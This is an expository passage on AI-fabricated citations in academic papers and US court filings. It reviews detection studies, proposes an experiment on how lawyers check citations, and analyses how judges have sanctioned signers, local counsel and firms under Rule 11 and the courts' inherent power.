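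*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references that GPTZero found in papers accepted at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They appeared in 53 papers, about 1% of the 4,841 that GPTZero scanned, and each paper had three to five reviewers. GPTZero sells detection software, so it has an interest in finding problems. Its figure is believable because its staff checked the flagged references by hand and 1% is roughly in line with academic counts for related conferences, but Sakai and colleagues' count is more reliable.

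*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers, all from the most recent part of its data. In one example, the title and conference were real, but every author was wrong. The people named were prominent scholars in the field who had published nothing together that year. In the terms used for court filings, this is a garbled citation, much like the one in Chen's footnote. Unlike a newcomer, an expert would have recognized the names and probably found the reference more convincing because of them.

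Reviewers were already missing ordinary reference errors before chatbots. *Technical editing of research reports in biomedical journals* (Wager and Middleton, 2008) pooled dozens of surveys and found that in the median survey 38% of references contained an error, such as a misspelled name or a wrong page. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and found that about a quarter of the claims attributed to sources were inaccurate, and about 12% seriously so. Topaz and colleagues' total is equivalent to about one fabricated reference in 31,000, while the median survey found ordinary errors in more than one in three. The comparison is rough because the older surveys counted trivial slips that would not stop a reader from finding the source.

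Peer review was never a check on references, because reviewers judge the argument and methods and generally assume that the cited work is real. That assumption was safe for decades, since people who got a reference wrong were almost always miscopying a reference to something real. Reviewers miss a lot even when judging methods. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper, and training barely improved this.

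The published counts, like court records, can't give a detection rate, because nobody has counted the papers that were rejected for an invented reference or whose authors removed one after a reviewer noticed it. Authors can also revise a paper between acceptance and publication, so some of these references may have been added after review, as Reeves's were added after the drafter had finished his research.

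Flagging references that don't match a database isn't enough to identify fabricated ones. In the computing education study, researchers started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as fabricated after conservative manual checking. Some of the other 434 may also be fabricated, but a journal that followed up every mismatch would spend most of its time on references with ordinary errors. A law firm should get a smaller share of false alarms, since case citations follow a stricter format and Westlaw covers most of what lawyers cite.

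### How to test senior lawyers and expert witnesses

The missing experiment would have to measure separately how often reviewers open a cited source and how often they notice a problem once it is open. The chance of catching a false citation is the product of the two rates. If senior lawyers open a tenth of the citations and recognize every false one they open, they will catch about a tenth of the false ones, and more training in recognizing fabrications would not help. If they open most of the citations but miss the garbled ones, training or software might help. The court records suggest that the larger problem is not opening the source for fabricated citations and not noticing the error for garbled ones, but the records include only reviewers who failed.

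Participants would be partners with at least fifteen years' experience and associates in their first three years, working on briefs in their own specialty. Each would get a draft with about twenty citations and access to Westlaw, and software would record which sources they opened. They should get the ordinary instruction to review the draft for filing, since telling them to look for fake cases would put them in the position of an opposing lawyer. One citation would be fabricated, one garbled, and one a real case that doesn't support the claim. Some drafts should have no planted errors, so that participants who have heard about the study can't be sure there is anything to find.

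Liu and colleagues have already built much of the material for testing lawyers, a set of 1,300 excerpts from briefs with planted errors modeled on those in real filings. They used it to test AI checkers. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score of 55.0%, which also counts false alarms, implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were right. Giving the same excerpts to lawyers would show whether experienced partners do better.

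The researchers would then tell half the participants that a respected colleague had written the draft and the other half that a junior lawyer had. Separately, they would tell half that a cite-check would follow. If the accounts from *Lacey* and *Jordan* are accurate, the lawyers who expected a later check should open fewer sources. The researchers could also tell a further group that AI had helped with the draft, to test whether disclosure, which Copeland omitted, changes what reviewers do.

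The experiment would need about 180 lawyers to test the effects of seniority and the promised cite-check separately. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 50%, at a 5% significance level and 80% power, takes about 90 people on each side of a comparison, and each factor splits the same pool in half. Testing whether the promise affects partners more than associates would take several times as many lawyers, and partners' time is expensive. Firms could contribute that time as part of the training that most US states already require of lawyers.

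A version for expert witnesses could give each expert a draft declaration in their own field, written from their bullet points, with footnotes that a law firm has supposedly formatted. One footnote would attribute a real article to the wrong authors, and another would cite a nonexistent article under the name of someone the expert knows. Researchers would again measure which sources the experts open before signing. Jeff Hancock's case suggests a variation in which half of the experts build the bibliography in the reference software they use for journal articles.

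A laboratory study would still overstate how well people detect false citations, since participants know they are being watched and the planted errors are more common than real ones. Airport security partly addresses this problem with software that projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags during ordinary shifts, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. A firm could similarly plant a false citation in an occasional draft before the cite-check. This would measure detection under working conditions and expose checkers to false citations more often, which the mammogram results suggest would help. The firm would need a reliable way to remove the planted citation before filing, to avoid submitting it to a court.

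## Whom the courts hold responsible for the missed check

Most of the lawyers in these cases believed that someone else was checking the citations, and judges have rarely accepted that as an excuse. They rely on the principle, which predates chatbots, that whoever signs a court filing is responsible for all of it, however the team divided the work. But they have applied it unevenly to people who did much the same thing.

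### A duty the signer cannot hand over

In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), a majority of the US Supreme Court held that Rule 11, as it then stood, allowed a judge to penalize only the individual who signed a paper, not the law firm in which the signer was a partner. The rule's purpose was to impress on the signer a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" for the paper. A signer may let a colleague do the research, but trusting the colleague is no defence if the research is wrong.

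Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented alone, thought that a firm facing penalties would have more reason to monitor its lawyers. The rule moved toward his position in 1993, and a firm is now jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances, but the signer's own duty has not changed.

How much each signer must do is less clear. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla applied *Park v. Kim*, an appeals court ruling that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that those authorities exist. If each signer must do this separately, a brief with five signers needs five complete cite-checks.

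In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers in the signature blocks of two filings for the company Lexos had violated Rule 11, because the filings contained fabricated and misrepresented authority. It released one lawyer from further sanctions. Mealey's *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (2026) reports fines totaling $12,000 on four lawyers in what appears to be the same case.

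### Similar parts, different penalties

In the cases already described, judges punished someone in nearly every role and let off someone else in the same role.

| Part played | Penalized | Not penalized |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI tool | Reeves (*Johnson*), Ayala (*Wadsworth*) | Copeland (*Lacey*), whose firm paid |
| Signed a filing with citations that someone else supplied | Cranford (*Johnson*) | Schwartz (*Cohen*) |
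| Read the draft but not the authorities | Lunsford (*Johnson*), Mason (*Jordan*) | Keech (*Lacey*), whose firm paid |
| Appeared in the signature block without reading the filing | Morgan and Goody (*Wadsworth*) | Chism and Potter (*Johnson*) |
| Employed the lawyers | Ellis George and K&L Gates (*Lacey*), Goldberg Segalla (*Jordan*) | Butler Snow (*Johnson*), Morgan & Morgan (*Wadsworth*) |
| Filed an expert's false citations | LeDoux's lawyer | Minnesota's lawyers (*Kohls*), Latham (*Concord*) |

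Some of these differences have a good explanation. Judge Manasco released Daniel Chism because he was an associate with no supervisory role and nothing in the record suggested that he had allowed anyone to use his signature. Morgan and Goody never claimed that Ayala had used their signatures without permission. The deciding factor was whether a lawyer had agreed to the use of their signature, and a lawyer who agrees can ask to see the document.

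*Three Strikes and You're Out*, in the National Law Review, reports that a New York lawyer let other people use his court login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorized. One of the papers contained a chatbot's note introducing "a revised and more coherent version of the text". In August 2025 the magistrate judge recommended sanctions because the lawyer had abandoned his duties under Rule 11. She treated the signs of AI drafting as evidence of that, not as a separate offence.

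Schwartz avoided a penalty in *Cohen* largely because of where he filed. A judge who raises a Rule 11 problem without a request from the other side must meet a higher standard, and federal appeals courts disagree about what it is. In New York the judge must find subjective bad faith, so negligence isn't enough. In Alabama the conduct must be "akin to contempt", which Judge Manasco did not read as requiring subjective bad faith. Schwartz might therefore have been penalized for the same carelessness in her court.

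### Why Rule 11 did not reach the Butler Snow motions

Manasco could not use Rule 11 in *Johnson v. Dunn* because, since 1993, the rule has excluded motions under Rules 26 to 37, which govern discovery. Butler Snow filed the first motion under Rule 30 and the second under Rule 37. The committee that wrote the exclusion expected the discovery rules to supply their own standards and penalties.

Judge Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama found that the discovery rules did not let her punish a false statement of law in a discovery motion. She wrote that this was apparently "an unintended anomaly". Butler Snow had not tried to exploit it, and had argued about the right penalty under Rule 11 without mentioning that the rule excludes discovery motions.

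Alabama's professional conduct rules did not clearly apply either. They forbid a lawyer to "knowingly" make a false statement of law to a court, and these lawyers had cited fabricated cases because none of them checked the citations. The district's own disciplinary rule mostly incorporates those rules, so it had the same limit.

That left the court's inherent power to control its own proceedings and discipline the lawyers in them without relying on a written rule. A judge can use this power to impose severe penalties, but the standard is higher. Rule 11 requires only that a lawyer's inquiry was objectively unreasonable, while Manasco had to find bad faith or conduct "tantamount to" it to use inherent power. Recklessness alone is not enough, although a judge without direct evidence of bad faith can infer it from conduct so egregious that nothing else would explain it.

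She applied this test to each lawyer separately. Reeves's case was the easiest, because he had ignored repeated warnings and verified nothing. Lunsford had neither tried to verify the motions nor asked anyone else to. She also counted against him that he led the group and had tried to avoid the hearing.

The judge wrote that Cranford's conduct would have been a "textbook Rule 11 violation" if the motions had not concerned discovery. Under the stricter test, she relied on the fact that he twice made no effort to check the citations, when very little effort would have exposed them. This is the least convincing of her three findings. Cranford did what his group had always done and did not know that Reeves had used ChatGPT, which looks more like habitual negligence than conduct only bad faith could explain. Her strongest argument is that he knew what his signature meant and still looked nothing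 up. Reeves had asked her not to punish his colleagues for his error, but she gave all three the same penalties.

### When firms pay

The gap in Rule 11 also helped the firm. Butler Snow had conceded its joint responsibility under the rule and asked the court to penalize only the firm, which is close to what happened in *Lacey*. But because Manasco was using the court's inherent power, she had to decide whether the firm itself had acted in bad faith. She found that its warnings, AI policies and investigation were reasonable, and she released it.

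Wilner had applied the same phrase to the *Lacey* lawyers collectively and made only their firms pay. That fits a case where each firm relied on the other, and punishing only Copeland would have ignored K&L Gates's role.

Manasco's reasons for releasing Butler Snow are weaker if the aim is to prevent a repeat, because the policies she credited covered the use of AI but not the group's custom about who checks a colleague's additions.

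Other judges have also been lenient with firms, as in *Wadsworth*. Krebs (2026) reports in *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* that in November 2026 a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery ordered a lawyer at Richards Layton & Finger to pay $2,500 for failing to verify a brief but did not penalize the firm.

Under Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's July 2024 guidance on generative AI, law firm managers should set clear policies on AI use, and supervisors should make reasonable efforts to see that people follow them. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task, but lawyers must review AI output for court filings, including its citations, and correct errors before submitting it.

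The opinion is advisory. It fits Reeves and Lunsford better than Cranford because, like the firms' policies, it mainly addresses people who know that AI is involved. A lawyer who receives an ordinary-looking draft from a partner has to rely on the older duty to check what he signs.

### Local counsel at the end of the line

Local counsel often get a brief after everyone else has finished with it. The *Wadsworth* court fined local counsel Taly Goody $1,000 over motions she had never received. In *Versant Funding v. Teras* (2025), a Florida federal judge penalized local counsel for filing a response without checking its citations, although he had not helped draft it.

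Blaze News' *Livid judge cancels trial and busts lawyers for faking briefs with AI* (2026) reports that both sides in a Mississippi fee dispute filed invented citations, and that the local counsel on each side admitted signing without reviewing. Judge Sharion Aycock called the case "a prime example of the risk associated with serving as a rubberstamp". A lawyer posting on X reported fines of $1,000 to $3,500 and a two-year disqualification from practice in the district.

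A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a 2025 brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two (Keckley, 2026, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The third, local counsel, said that he had received the brief at the last minute, and he accepted responsibility anyway. Because he was still in breach, the ruling treats late delivery as a reason not to punish rather than an exception to the duty to check citations.

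Delaware's procedures make late delivery likely. The post *pro hac*, on practice there, explains that the federal court's rules require a Delaware lawyer to file all the papers in a case, even if an out-of-state firm does the work. Every brief therefore passes through a local lawyer who may know little about it and has a deadline approaching. That lawyer could also be a useful checker. They haven't spent weeks with the draft and don't already know which source a footnote was supposed to cite, so they read it more as an opposing lawyer would.

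Local counsel can check the citations only if the brief arrives early enough. Sparing those who had no time is fair, but it gives them less reason to insist on having time. It might be better to penalize the lawyers who sent the brief late and expect local counsel to ask for an extension. When a lawyer blamed a deadline, Judge Kai Scott of the federal court in Philadelphia wrote that the court "would have readily granted" him an extension, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *It Will Be Your Name and License on the Line, Not Chatgpt's* (2026).

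In *Lifetime Well v. IBSpot* (2026), a senior lawyer in New York had not read the cases in a memorandum written by a new junior lawyer she supervised, and she had asked local counsel to sign and file it. Judge Mark Kearney of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found both signers in breach. He also criticized the senior lawyer for firing the junior lawyer instead of treating the mistake as a lesson.

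Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) reports that one signer had to pay $4,000 to a legal services charity and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers. The pronoun "his" suggests that the second signer was local counsel and that the supervisor paid. That division seems about right, since she had the most opportunity to prevent the error.

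### Experts and the lawyers who file their words

Responsibility is harder to assign when an expert supplies the false citation, because the lawyer hired the expert for their knowledge. In the *Kohls v. Ellison* order that Hefter reproduces, Judge Provinzino did not penalize the state's lawyers for Jeff Hancock's declaration, but she reminded them of the personal responsibility described in *Pavelic*. She suggested that a reasonable inquiry "may now require attorneys to ask their witnesses" whether they used AI and how they verified its output.

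Hancock would presumably have said yes to the first question, since he later openly defended his use of GPT-4o. The second would have been more useful, because admitting that he had not run the references through the software he used for his articles might have prompted him or the lawyers to do it.

The suggestion would have made no difference in *Concord* or *LeDoux*, where the lawyers had used the AI tools themselves, so neither case tested whether failing to question an expert breaches Rule 11.

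Formal Opinion 512 doesn't settle this either. It came out more than five months before the *Kohls* ruling and deals with lawyers and the people they supervise, a group that doesn't easily include an expert who is supposed to reach an independent opinion. But a lawyer can check that an expert's sources exist without interfering with the opinion, so the expert's independence is no reason to skip that check.

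### Flycatcher: a client loses the case

Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, one of many defendants in a trademark suit in New York. In June 2025 he filed a brief that cited more than a dozen nonexistent cases and included several false quotations. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, found the errors and gave him a chance to tell the court. Feldman asked MacMull to review a corrected draft, in effect asking another party's lawyer to check his citations, and MacMull refused.

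Feldman told Judge Failla that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, and he admitted that he had not fully cite-checked it himself. He no longer paid for a full legal database, and he said he hadn't had time to go to a bar association library where he could use Westlaw or Lexis. Failla wrote that "if Mr. Feldman could not verify a citation, he should not have cited it."

He repeated the mistake twice after MacMull's warning. His answer to the show-cause order attributed to *Mata* a quotation from an article on the website of Goldberg Segalla, the firm in the Chicago lead paint case. Then, two weeks before the hearing, he filed a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case.

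On February 5, 2026, Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on whether it had infringed the trademarks. She found that Feldman had acted in bad faith, had ignored every warning and would probably do it again, and that a lesser penalty would not be enough. She left the damages for later and let MacMull apply for legal fees from Feldman.

Nothing in Failla's account suggests that Affable knew what its lawyer was doing. She relied on a 1962 Supreme Court ruling that a client has to bear the consequences of its lawyer's acts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) notes that Affable can probably sue Feldman for malpractice, but Affable would have to find another lawyer and prove its losses. A default was probably the surest way to stop the false filings, but it put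 the heaviest penalty on the party least able to check a citation.

### Should the signer take the blame?

The judges' main argument is that the check is easy. When a lawyer named Rajan, who had practised for nearly 40 years, blamed his errors partly on not normally doing court work, Scott replied that any first-semester law student knows to make sure a case supports the point. Legal Newsline's *Pennsylvania lawyer dodges fine despite AI blunder* reports a similar argument from Judge Jane Roth, of the appeals court covering Pennsylvania. Her two colleagues reprimanded a lawyer without fining him, but she wanted a heavier penalty. She wrote that lawyers have always had to verify what they file, so "No forewarning is necessary" before a court punishes them for not checking AI output.

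The short time a check takes supports the courts' view. At three minutes per lookup, Larry Mason could have checked in about three hours whether all 58 cases in the Chicago motion existed. Reading them would have taken much longer, but a lookup would have exposed *Mack* as fabricated.

Lunsford, Mason and Guyer all said that lawyers sharing a case are not expected to recheck each other's citations. They were defending themselves, but they have a point. If all five Lexos signers had to read every case, the client would pay for the same work five times, and the experiments on shared checking suggest that the later checks might not be very careful.

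That is a good argument against doing five cite-checks, but it doesn't excuse having none, and nobody had checked the invented cases in *Johnson*, *Wadsworth* or *Lacey*. Manasco faulted Lunsford for not even asking someone else to check, which suggests a compromise in which one named person does the full cite-check and the other signers refuse to sign until that person confirms it is finished. Gordon Rees adopted a similar rule. A signer who received a false confirmation would still be responsible under *Pavelic*, but a judge would have good reason to be lenient.

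The critics are also right that punishing a signer doesn't necessarily change how a firm works. Marshall's dissent in *Pavelic* is the best legal version of this argument. It gives less support to the claim that courts simply punish whoever signed last, because the person who used the AI tool or supervised the work was usually punished too. A better criticism is that judges often excuse firms because they have AI policies, without asking whether anyone checked the citations.

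Manasco thought the number of cases showed that fines and embarrassment don't deter lawyers. Rajan is an example, since he had already paid more than $73,000 in sanctions. But courts see only the lawyers whom penalties failed to deter, and AI use was growing at the same time, so the number of cases can't show how many lawyers began checking their citations for fear of a penalty.

Butler Snow's case suggests that the threat of a penalty against the firm can be enough to make it act. Three days after Manasco ordered it to explain itself, the firm promised to review every authority in every filing. She released it without a penalty two months later. The promise doesn't show whether the firm followed the new procedure, but it addressed the custom that had let the citations through. The penalties on Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford could not do that by themselves.
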